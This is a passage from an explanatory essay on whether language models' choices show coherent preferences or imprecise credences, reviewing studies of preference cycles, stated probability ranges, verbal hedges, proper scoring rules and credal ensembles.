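This model fitted the choices of larger language models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The larger models also chose more decisively. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign of completeness, but the models had no response option for pairs of outcomes they could not rank.

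Some models always answered "A" to close comparisons, whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. An indifferent model should take the money at $3,001, but these amounts are too far apart to test that, so the example is equally consistent with a model that has no ranking of the car and $3,000. In either case, averaging over the two orders gives a 50% preference, which the fitted model represents as a tie.

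### What each explanation predicts

A single cycle is very weak evidence. Suppose an AI with one noisy ordering picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 69% of the time. If it makes each choice once, in separate conversations, its picks form a cycle 22% of the time. Picking at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know how often the AI picks each option in each pair.

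*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) lists three conditions on these frequencies, each stricter than the one before. Suppose an AI picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 50% of the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 60%, the lower of the two frequencies.
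- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the higher of the two.

One noisy ordering satisfies the strong condition if the noise is independent and has the same spread for every option, as in the model in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). Choice probabilities then depend only on differences in average utility, and the difference between A and C is at least as large as the difference between A and B or between B and C.

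Mazeika and colleagues let the spread differ between options, so their model guarantees only the moderate condition. For example, suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The AI then picks A over B 63% of the time and B over C 92% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time.

A mixture of orderings can violate even the weak condition. If an AI follows the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Voting theorists have long known that a group can produce such cycles even when each member has a consistent ranking. But any one ordering contains at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so their frequencies cannot add up to more than 200%. If an AI shows each preference 80% of the time, the total is 240%, so it is not following any mixture of orderings.

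No such limit applies when an AI picks arbitrarily between options it doesn't rank. An AI that tosses a coin makes each choice in the cycle half the time. So does one that always picks the first option listed, if the experimenter lists each option first equally often. An AI whose choice in each pair depends on incidental wording could complete the cycle every time.

| Explanation | Frequencies of A over B, B over C and C over A |
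|---|---|
| One ordering with equal, independent noise | Never all above 50%; strong condition holds |
| One ordering with unequal, independent noise | Never all above 50%; moderate condition holds |
| Weighted mixture of orderings | Can all be above 50%; total at most 200% |
| No ranking, arbitrary picks | Anything |

### What the weights add

Suppose tickets A, B and C pay the same prize if teams A, B and C, respectively, win a tournament. The three members of a committee disagree about the teams' chances.

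| Member | A wins | B wins | C wins | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If this committee is a representor, its members have no weights. They disagree about every pair of tickets, so the AI does not rank them, and we cannot predict how often it will pick each ticket.

In a mixture, each member's weight is how often the AI acts on that member's opinion. The AI picks A over B 70% of the time, because the first and third members favour A. It picks B over C 90% of the time and C over A 40% of the time.

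Averaging the committee members' opinions with these weights gives the teams chances of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. An AI with those credences would never pick C over A, so the weighted committee is not equivalent to a single sharp credence. The mixture describes an AI whose credences are sharp on every occasion but can vary between occasions, whereas a representor describes an AI whose credences are imprecise on each occasion.

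### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the noise explanation on seven open models. In two tasks, the models gave opinions on which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, with dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. In the other two, they answered factual questions about which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings.

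For each triple of items, they measured how far the frequencies fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and simulated the shortfall that a single noisy ordering would produce by chance. The measured shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task. It was larger in all 28 combinations when they analysed each wording and order separately to rule out effects of the prompt. The average excess over chance varied a great deal. It was typically about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities.

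Chawla and colleagues write that every model with a single noisy utility satisfies the strong condition, and they count the one in *Utility Engineering* among them. But that model allows unequal noise, so it need not satisfy the condition. Their test therefore rules out only a single ordering with equal, independent noise. Some of the cycles they found are harder to reconcile with a single ordering. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If each of these is a true majority, no single ordering with independent noise fits, even if the noise is unequal.

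They then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the model draws an ordering according to the weights. It then either picks one of the two items with equal probability or chooses with a probability that depends on how far apart they are in that ordering. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 3 if three orderings share it equally.

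| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The numbers near 5 are uncertain, because in simulations the method recovered up to four orderings well but recovered five less reliably. The mixture usually predicted answers about new pairs at least as well as a single ordering. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

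In nine of the 28 combinations, one ordering has all or nearly all the weight. Yet these combinations also failed the test for a single noisy ordering, so a mixture of orderings cannot have caused their failures. Unequal noise could have caused them, and so could noise that affects several items together, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they cannot distinguish from a mixture.

### Cycles about facts

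The questions about cities and isotopes matter most here because they concern the models' beliefs. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seems to have two conflicting beliefs about Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city. Two of its orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third among the 50 cities, while its main ordering puts it forty-first. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple.

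Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The mixture suggests that the model's opinion changes from one answer to the next. The 41% may not be the model's credence that Denver is a very large city, because a model with a steady credence of 0.41 that always gave the likelier answer would never classify Denver that way.

Chawla and colleagues also think that a well-calibrated model should produce no cycles on factual questions. This is true if the model knows the answers, but an uncertain model can have sharp, coherent credences that lead to a cycle. Suppose it considers three rankings of cities by population equally likely: ABC, BCA and CAB. Its credence is then 2/3 that A is larger than B, 2/3 that B is larger than C, and 2/3 that C is larger than A. If it always gives the likelier answer, its answers will form a cycle every time, even though there is no noise, mixture or imprecision.

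The cycle arises because answering "A" is a bet on a different proposition when the rival city changes. A ticket on a fixed event, such as one that pays if Denver is larger than Detroit, has the same expected utility whatever we compare it with. An AI that maximises expected utility with one set of sharp credences would therefore not produce a cycle among such tickets.

### Rankings that appear only on average

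In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested single orderings and mixtures separately. They asked five models, with reasoning turned off, which of two situations was morally worse. The situations violated seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. The five models, six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They read the models' probabilities directly from the first token of the answer.

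In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ordering agreed with the model's answers at least half the time on every pair, but in only eight did one agree at least 90% of the time on every pair. A mixture of orderings fitted just 13 sets.

A set of choices can fit a single ordering at the 50% threshold without fitting any mixture of orderings. If a model always picks A over B and B over C, every ordering in the mixture must put A above C, so the model should always pick A over C. If it does so only half the time, no mixture fits, although the ordering ABC still fits at the 50% threshold. The choice of threshold matters. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, avoid relying on a single threshold by converting choice frequencies into a family of definite choices, one for each value of a parameter, and checking each for consistency.

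Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast moved physical harm from the worst violation to second from the bottom, and most of its other rankings reversed too. This is roughly what we would expect if position decided most of its answers.

Once Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture. None of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12 sets fitted a mixture, but their average did. Averaging sets that fit a mixture always gives a set that fits one, but averaging sets that don't can also produce one that does. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across wordings and presentation orders, so some of their orderings may reflect differences between prompts.

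### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

People often choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price for the second. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in 1971. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behave similarly. When they chose between gambles and priced them in separate sessions, their choices and prices conflicted 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. Conflicts were much less common when one gamble was plainly better.

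Noise alone would not produce this pattern. Suppose a model favours the safer gamble 70% of the time, both when choosing and when pricing. It will choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, and do the opposite equally often. A mixture with fixed weights would also produce the two reversals equally often. But at the lowest reasoning settings, the four models chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher in 39% of cases, and did the opposite in under 10%.

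The kind of question affected which gamble the models favoured. The weights of a mixture might change with the question. A model with no ranking of the gambles might also be swayed by whatever the question emphasises, perhaps the chance of winning when it chooses and the size of the prize when it sets a price. But the prompts stated all the chances, so imprecise credences about winning are not a plausible cause. If the models had a gap in their preferences, it probably came from their values, as Ben's did.

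### One hundred ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned each outcome they took from *Utility Engineering* into a ladder of seven tiers, from worst to best. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the greatest happiness of their life. They kept 100 ladders after checking them with human reviewers and another AI, then compared every tier with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each.

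A model should pick tier 4 over a statement X at least as often as it picks tier 3 over X. Ajayi and colleagues therefore plotted how often a model picked each tier over X, and counted the curve as monotone if it never fell from one tier to the next. Across 16 setups, models picked the better of two tiers on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves were monotone.

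Turning on reasoning raised the share of monotone curves from 41% to 59% for GPT-5.4 and from 25% to 58% for its smallest version, Nano. The gain for Claude Opus 4.6 was smaller, from 76% to 80%, and GLM-4.5's share fell from 80% to 71%. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, which is evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

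The online summary of *Incoherent Values?* gives an example in which GLM-4.5 compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose the person's happiness when that happiness rose from tier 3 to tier 4, and again from tier 6 to tier 7.

### Strict cycles or arbitrary picks

A curve can fall without a cycle. If a model picks tier 3 over the alligator 80% of the time and tier 4 over it 75% of the time, the curve isn't monotone, but the model favours both tiers over the alligator. A cycle requires the model to pick tier 3 over the alligator more than half the time and tier 4 less than half. The 59.5% figure does not distinguish between these cases.

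Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models usually chose decisively, with frequencies near 0% or 100%. But they set the temperature to zero, so even a slight leaning would look like a firm preference.

The results fit a model that can rank levels of happiness but has no ranking of happiness against alligators. Such a model could pick tier 3 over the alligator and the alligator over tier 4 while still preferring tier 4 to tier 3, as in the small-improvement test. Noise could also explain the results if it affects neighbouring tiers in the same way, because it would then cancel out when the model compares two tiers but not when it compares either with an alligator. Some tiers may also be too similar for a model to distinguish, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge.

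Cycles are rarer when the options are easier to compare. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models choosing between investment portfolios scored between 0.957 and 1.000 on a transitivity index.

Asking the same questions more times may not settle the matter. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) prove in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* that, under certain assumptions, an agent with truly nontransitive preferences behaves exactly like one with transitive but random choices.

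Changing the default would be more informative. An experimenter could tell the AI that the alligator will live unless it chooses the person's happiness, and then make the person's happiness the default. An AI that strictly prefers the alligator should choose it both times. An AI that has no ranking and follows Bewley's rule should keep whichever outcome is the default. An indifferent AI might do the same, but the small-improvement test would tell the two apart.

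All the outcomes on these ladders are certain, so even a proven gap would be in values rather than credences. To test credences, we could build the ladder from wheel tickets with different chances of winning and compare each with a rain ticket that has the same prize. The table shows how often three AIs would pick the wheel ticket.

| Wheel's chance of winning | Noisy choices, credence 0.45 | Credence 0.35 in 30% of conversations, 0.55 in the rest | Credences from 0.3 to 0.6, coin toss if unranked |
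|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 27% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 73% | 30% | 50% |
| 65% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The first AI picks the wheel ticket more often as the ticket's chance of winning rises. For the other two, the rate stays flat over a middle range of chances. If the second AI had each of its two credences in half of its conversations, its column would be identical to the third AI's.

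We can still tell these two apart by letting the AI reason about the rain once and then asking about the 40% and 50% wheels in separate copies of the conversation. If the reasoning settles which credence the second AI has, it will never pick the 40% wheel over the rain ticket in one copy and the rain ticket over the 50% wheel in the other. The first AI will do so about 7% of the time, and the third 25% of the time. But if the third AI always picked the rain ticket when it had no ranking, it would make the same choices as an AI with a sharp credence of 0.6.

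## Stated probability ranges and verbal hedges

We can ask an AI for its credences instead of inferring them from its bets and refusals. A language model might reply that the chance of rain is "between 30% and 60%", or that rain is "fairly likely".

Taken at face value, the first reply describes a representor with a lower probability of 0.3 and an upper probability of 0.6. But an AI with a sharp credence of 0.45 might give the same reply when speaking loosely. It might also be estimating a frequency, such as the share of similar days on which it rained. If it considers every share from 30% to 60% equally likely, its credence in rain tomorrow is exactly 0.45. Or it may have picked up the phrase from human forecasters, in which case the range may be unrelated to anything else it does.

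We can tell some of these possibilities apart by how the AI trades the rain ticket, assuming trading is free and an AI with imprecise credences follows Bewley's rule.

| What "between 30% and 60%" expresses | Offer to buy at 0.40 | Offer to sell at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Credences from 0.3 to 0.6 | Declines | Declines |
| A sharp credence of 0.45, loosely worded | Accepts | Accepts |
| An estimate of how often it rains on such days | Accepts | Accepts |
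| An imitated manner of speaking | Anything | Anything |

Like a stated probability range, the phrase "fairly likely" could express a vague credence, a sharp credence of 0.7, a rough frequency or a habit of hedging.

### Asking for two numbers

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked language models directly for probability ranges. For each candidate answer to a question, they asked for the smallest probability of being correct that the model considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. This wording may make the results harder to interpret, because a model could report the range of opinions that reasonable people might defend instead of its own.

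A program then adds up the lower probabilities and repeats the request if their sum exceeds 1, since no probability function could satisfy them all. The upper probabilities should add up to at least 1, but Yang and colleagues did not check this because their overall score uses only the lower ones.

Suppose a model gives these ranges for three answers, exactly one of which is correct.

| Answer | Lower probability | Upper probability |
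|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The imprecision score is the widest gap between the lower and upper probability of any event, including combinations such as "A or B". Here it is 0.30, the gap for A. With many answers, the widest gap takes a long time to find, because each extra answer doubles the number of events. Yang and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on the score, 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, which in the example is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The bound is crude, because with these three lower probabilities the true score could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the upper probabilities. When only one answer matters, they use the width of its range.

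Ranges can also pass the check on sums when one of their bounds is impossible to reach. If the model had given A an upper probability of 0.90, the program would have accepted it, although the lower probabilities of B and C add up to 0.20, which leaves at most 0.80 for A.

### Ranges that track errors

Yang and colleagues built a puzzle that let them vary ignorance and randomness separately. Its hidden rule replaces each letter of a word with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. Each letter of the result also has a fixed chance of appearing in lower case. GPT-5-mini saw some examples and had to transform a new word. A model can learn the rule from more examples, but it still cannot know which letters of a new word will be in lower case.

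Yang and colleagues kept the number of examples at 80 and raised the chance of lower case from 0 to 50%. The model's confidence in its answer, stated as a single number, fell steadily, but the width of its ranges hardly changed. Yang and colleagues then fixed the chance at 25% and varied the number of examples. The ranges narrowed as the model made fewer errors, but its single-number confidence stayed too low.

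Imprecise credences should follow this pattern, being wide when evidence is lacking and narrow for a coin known to be fair. But an AI with a sharp credence in every answer could show the same pattern if it were estimating an unknown frequency. The range of its estimate would narrow as it saw more examples, and after 80 it would be fairly narrow whether lower case was rare or common.

The tests on real questions used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 200 questions from each of three collections and five repetitions. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice exam questions. MAQA and AmbigQA contain open-ended factual questions, and Yang and colleagues used only those with a single right answer for this comparison. The table shows how often a wrong answer came with more uncertainty than a right one, where guessing would give 50%.

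| Questions | GPT-5, single number | GPT-5, range | Gemini, single number | Gemini, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86% | 86% | 73% | 79% |
| MAQA | 76% | 77% | 69% | 73% |
| AmbigQA | 78% | 77% | 67% | 71% |

Ranges had the best average rank of the ten methods compared, but most of their advantage over a single confidence number came from Gemini. For GPT-5, the width of a range predicted errors about as well as a single confidence number did. We would expect this if the model had a single estimate of how likely it was to be right and gave wider ranges when that estimate was low.

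### Whether the ranges guide choices

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the ranges could explain which answer a model chose on AmbigQA. When every answer carries the same prize, Γ-maximin recommends the answer with the highest lower probability. This rule matched the models' choices better than choosing the answer with the highest upper probability, and better than two rules based on single probabilities.

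This is weaker evidence for imprecise credences than it sounds, because the rules often agree. In the example above, A has the highest lower probability, upper probability and midpoint. The rules disagree only in cases such as a range of 0.35 to 0.45 for A and 0.30 to 0.60 for B, where Γ-maximin favours A although B has the higher midpoint. The expected-utility rule in the comparison used probabilities from a different procedure, in which the model answers clarified versions of the question. Using the midpoints of the same ranges would have made the comparison fairer.

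If a range guides an AI's choices, its width should affect them even when its midpoint stays the same. Suppose a model gives rain a probability between 0.43 and 0.47, and a train delay a probability between 0.30 and 0.60. Under Bewley's rule, it should buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains for 0.40, but decline a ticket that pays 1 if the train is delayed at the same price. If it buys both, it is probably choosing by the midpoint, which is 0.45 in each case. Evidence that narrows the stated range for the delay should also narrow the range of prices at which the model refuses to trade the delay ticket.

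An experimenter should ask for the range and offer the trades in separate copies of the same conversation, because a model that can see its stated range might follow it just to appear consistent. Yang and colleagues assume that stated uncertainty is approximately rational, and acknowledge that they cannot fully verify this. Such trades would be one way to test that assumption, much as Yamin and colleagues tested single stated probabilities against decisions.

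### What models mean by "unlikely"

Verbal hedges are harder to interpret than ranges because we first need to know which probabilities the model uses the words to express. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, to assign each of eleven expressions a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people.

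The models' average ratings put the words in the same order as people's and were close to them for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people place this word near 0 and others near 50.

The models generally gave the remaining words higher numbers than people did. A patient who hears from a model that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore think they are less probable than the number the model gives that word. The upward shift was about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues regard that difference as only suggestive. "Likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and almost 96 for the models, which is closer to the 100 expected of opposites.

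In a second experiment, each model received a number and chose a word for it, then converted that word back into a number in a separate query. Always answering 50 would produce an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15 and Mistral 7B by 27. GPT-5.5 used only 15 distinct numbers in its replies, which by itself makes an average error of at least 1.7 points unavoidable.

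In this second experiment, the prompts gave exact numbers, which the strongest models turned into vague words and then recovered fairly well. A hedge such as "fairly likely" is therefore weak evidence that the credence behind it is imprecise.

Variation in the numbers a model assigns to a word is also weak evidence that its credences are imprecise. When Petridis and colleagues asked for explanations, most models gave more consistent numbers, but the numbers that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 gave for "possible" varied much more. The word has several common interpretations, and a model may choose a different one each time without being any less certain about the event itself.

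### How reliable the hedged answers are

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities that people assign to 115 expressions, then had models answer questions using such expressions. For the older model GPT-4o, they calculated which probabilities for the expressions would best predict whether its answers to science questions were right.

| Expression | Value for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
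|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that models and people differ in how they express uncertainty in words. But the fitted values depend on how often GPT-4o was right as well as on the probabilities it used the words to express. If it used "very likely" to express 85% confidence and was right only 36% of the time, it was overconfident but used the phrase as people do. Some of the values may also rest on few examples. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all received exactly 0.355, and "likely" received zero, which is hard to take literally.

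The results on school mathematics problems are better evidence that some hedges don't reflect uncertainty. Under the probabilities people assign to hedges, GPT-4o expressed more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Fitted probabilities raised this to about 60%. The prompts supplied a list of hedges and asked the model to use them, so it may have added them mainly to comply.

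### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

Developers might hope to make stated ranges trustworthy by rewarding honest ones. For single numbers, this is possible with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast has a better expected score than any other. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0. An AI with credence p that reports q expects a loss of

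p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p.

The obvious way to score a probability range is to score its lower and upper ends separately and add the losses. Under quadratic loss, an AI whose credences run from 0.3 to 0.6 would then do better to report 0.45 for both ends. For any p in its set, the honest range has an expected loss of (0.3 − p)² + (0.6 − p)² + 2p(1 − p), while the false report has an expected loss of 2(0.45 − p)² + 2p(1 − p), which is 0.045 lower. If a developer trained a model with this score, the model's sharp forecasts would be poor evidence that it had sharp credences.

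Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, show that no scoring rule that gives a single real number is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. The full version of their proof appeared in 2012. The philosopher Jim Joyce holds both that accuracy makes credences rational and that sets of probability functions represent belief. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general theorem to argue that these two claims are incompatible.

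Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that if honesty is never worse than another report on any probability function in the forecaster's set, the score must be the same for every report.

To see why, suppose an AI's credences in rain run from 0 to 1. This range includes certainty that it will rain and certainty that it won't, so the honest report "0 to 1" must score at least as well as any other report whether or not it rains. Now suppose another AI's credences run from 0.3 to 0.6. For this AI, honestly reporting "0.3 to 0.6" must be at least as good as reporting "0 to 1". But "0 to 1" scores at least as well whether or not it rains, so the two reports must always score the same. The same argument applies to any range that includes a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

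### Bringing in the person who uses the forecast

Singh and colleagues respond by having the decision-maker who will act on the forecast first tell the forecaster how they will settle disagreements within the range, for example by averaging. The decision-maker then pays the forecaster a share of whatever the decision-maker gains. Under this scheme, the forecaster can't expect to earn more by lying, but may expect to earn just as much. If the decision-maker averages the two ends, "0.3 to 0.6" and a flat 0.45 lead to the same action and the same payment.

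In their solution, the decision-maker picks the rule at random after receiving the forecast, having announced only the chances of picking each one. For example, the decision-maker might give the lower end of the range a random weight w between 0 and 1 and the upper end a weight of 1 − w, then choose a number and incur a loss equal to its squared distance from the outcome. If the forecaster's credences run from 0.3 to 0.6, reporting that range leads to the best number for every w. Reporting 0.45 leads to the best number only when w is one half, and the expected loss is 0.0075 higher on average.

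The scheme requires the decision-maker to have a unique best action for every probability function. Different probabilities must also lead to different actions for small lies to reduce the forecaster's gains, so a simple choice about whether to take an umbrella would not be enough. Every possible weighting must have some chance of being selected, and the forecaster must care about its share of the gains.

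The hardest requirement for an AI to meet is to apply the decision-maker's weights to its own probability functions when it compares reports. An AI that follows Γ-maximin or Bewley's rule would not do this, so the proof does not guarantee that it would be honest. Even when the scheme works, it does not distinguish the belief state of a committee whose members give rain probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 from the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.6.

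In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary strictly proper score for single numbers instead of scoring ranges, and ask which forecasts the agent would find admissible. Under E-admissibility, these are exactly the probabilities in its set, so the committee of three would admit only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Under maximality, it would admit every forecast from 0.3 to 0.6. As with choices from larger menus, though, a single reply reveals only one admissible forecast.

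Under Γ-maximin, the agent reports a single number that depends on the scoring rule. With the Brier score, it reports 0.5 if its range of credences includes 0.5, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 0.5. An AI that reports this way would therefore say "50%" for rain whether its credences ran from 0.3 to 0.6 or from 0 to 1, and so would an AI with a sharp credence of 0.5.

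## Ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and credal classifiers

In the cases discussed so far, an interpreter has had to infer a set of probability functions from an AI's choices, refusals or words. Some AI systems contain several probability functions by design, and anyone with access to the system can read them directly. But whether the system has imprecise credences depends on what it does with those functions.

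### Three designs

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately for the same task. The networks usually share a design and training data but start from different random weights, so they give somewhat different probabilities. To classify a picture, the ensemble normally averages its members' probabilities and picks the class with the highest average.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training starts with a prior distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule, so weight settings that made the training data more probable gain probability. Each setting yields one probability for rain, and the network's prediction is the average over all settings. Computing the exact average takes too much computation, so programs draw a few settings at random and average their predictions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026),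 in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, drew ten settings per prediction and trained five networks for each deep ensemble.

A credal classifier outputs a set of probability functions, usually as a lower and an upper probability for each class. The simplest kind takes the lowest and highest probabilities that an ensemble's members give for each class. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, instead look up training examples that resemble the new case and keep every probability that fits their labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one.

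For example, suppose a weather classifier finds ten similar days, five of them rainy. The best-fitting probability of rain is 0.5, and any other probability p makes this record (4p(1 − p))⁵ times as likely as 0.5 does. If the classifier keeps every p for which this ratio is at least 0.05, its range is 0.16 to 0.84. With 100 similar days, half of them rainy, the range would shrink to 0.38 to 0.62.

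### The same members, different credences

Suppose the two members of an ensemble give an event E probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8. The system can trade a ticket that pays 1 if E happens. The table shows what the system does under three designs.

| Design | Buy at 0.10 | Buy at 0.50 | Sell at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the members' average | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Trades only if both members favour it | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
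| Declines if the members differ by more than 0.3 | Declines | Declines | Declines |

A system that averages its members acts on a credence of 0.6 in E, which is sharp however much the members disagree. If the system instead trades only when both members' credences favour the trade, it follows Bewley's rule, and the pair works as a representor.

The last design resembles a common engineering practice, in which a system hands a case to a person when its members disagree too much. The disagreement guides the system's choices, but not as a representor would. The system turns down the ticket at a price of 0.10 although both members value it at 0.4 or more, which none of the five decision rules discussed earlier would permit. A system could also pick a member at random for each decision, which would make it a mixture of sharp credences.

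The same reasoning applies to a Bayesian neural network. If it gives equal probability to two parameter settings, one that puts the probability of rain at 0.4 and one that puts it at 0.8, its averaged prediction is 0.6. A system that acts on this prediction has a sharp credence.

The network's uncertainty about its weights affects how much its credences should change with evidence. Suppose each setting gives rain the same probability on Monday and Tuesday and treats the two days as independent. The averaged probability of rain on both days is (0.4² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.40. If it rains on Monday, the credence in rain on Tuesday should rise from 0.60 to 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. An agent certain that the chance was 0.6 each day would stay at 0.60. Before Monday, both agents would pay the same price for a ticket on Tuesday's rain, so the spread over weights shows how far evidence would move a credence,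 not how imprecise the credence is.

Researchers can treat the same collection of predictions as an equally weighted distribution or as a credal set. Wang and colleagues did both with the outputs of six kinds of ensemble and Bayesian neural network, then compared how well the uncertainty in each version picked out likely errors and unfamiliar pictures. Neither version did better throughout, and the results depended heavily on how they measured the spread. Both versions used identical outputs, so the outputs alone could not make either description the correct one.

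### Credal Large Language Models

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) built a system whose answers do depend on the whole set.

1. The developers freeze a language model and train five adapters for it, which are small sets of extra weights that change its output. The adapters deliberately differ in size, in learning rate, in which parts of the model they modify, and in which sample of the training data they see.
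2. Each adapter gives every candidate answer a probability. The smallest and largest of the five are the answer's lower and upper probability.
3. The system commits to an answer if its lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every rival, which is interval dominance. Otherwise it presents all the answers that this rule doesn't exclude.

For multiple-choice questions, the system applies the rule to the first token of the answer. Open-ended questions are harder, because adapters can give the same answer in different words. In one example, a passage describes the festival of Diwali and the question is what families make for it. The five adapters' probabilities for starting the answer with "special" ranged from 0.03 to 0.94, mostly because some of them put more probability on "Special" with a capital letter, so the range does not represent imprecise credence about the festival.

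The system therefore writes out the likely answers, prompts every adapter to identify which ones mean the same, and adds up the probabilities of the answers that share a meaning. Here all the adapters classed the five candidates as equivalent, including "special food" and "special holiday meals". That meaning had a lower probability of 0.78, and the system correctly committed to it. The system also adds the total probability of the answers it never wrote out to the upper probability of every meaning, so an incomplete search makes it more cautious.

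Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, the systems committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of questions and were right on 89% to 98% of those. On CoQA, which has open-ended questions about a passage, they committed on 31% to 48% and were right at least 91% of the time. On TriviaQA with a passage supplied, they committed on 1% to 6% of questions, partly because the adapters formatted their answers differently.

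The most useful comparison is with averaging the same five adapters. The table gives the percentage of right answers when each method answers the 80% of questions it is most confident about. The averaging columns show the result from the better of two confidence scores, one of which also takes the adapters' disagreement into account.

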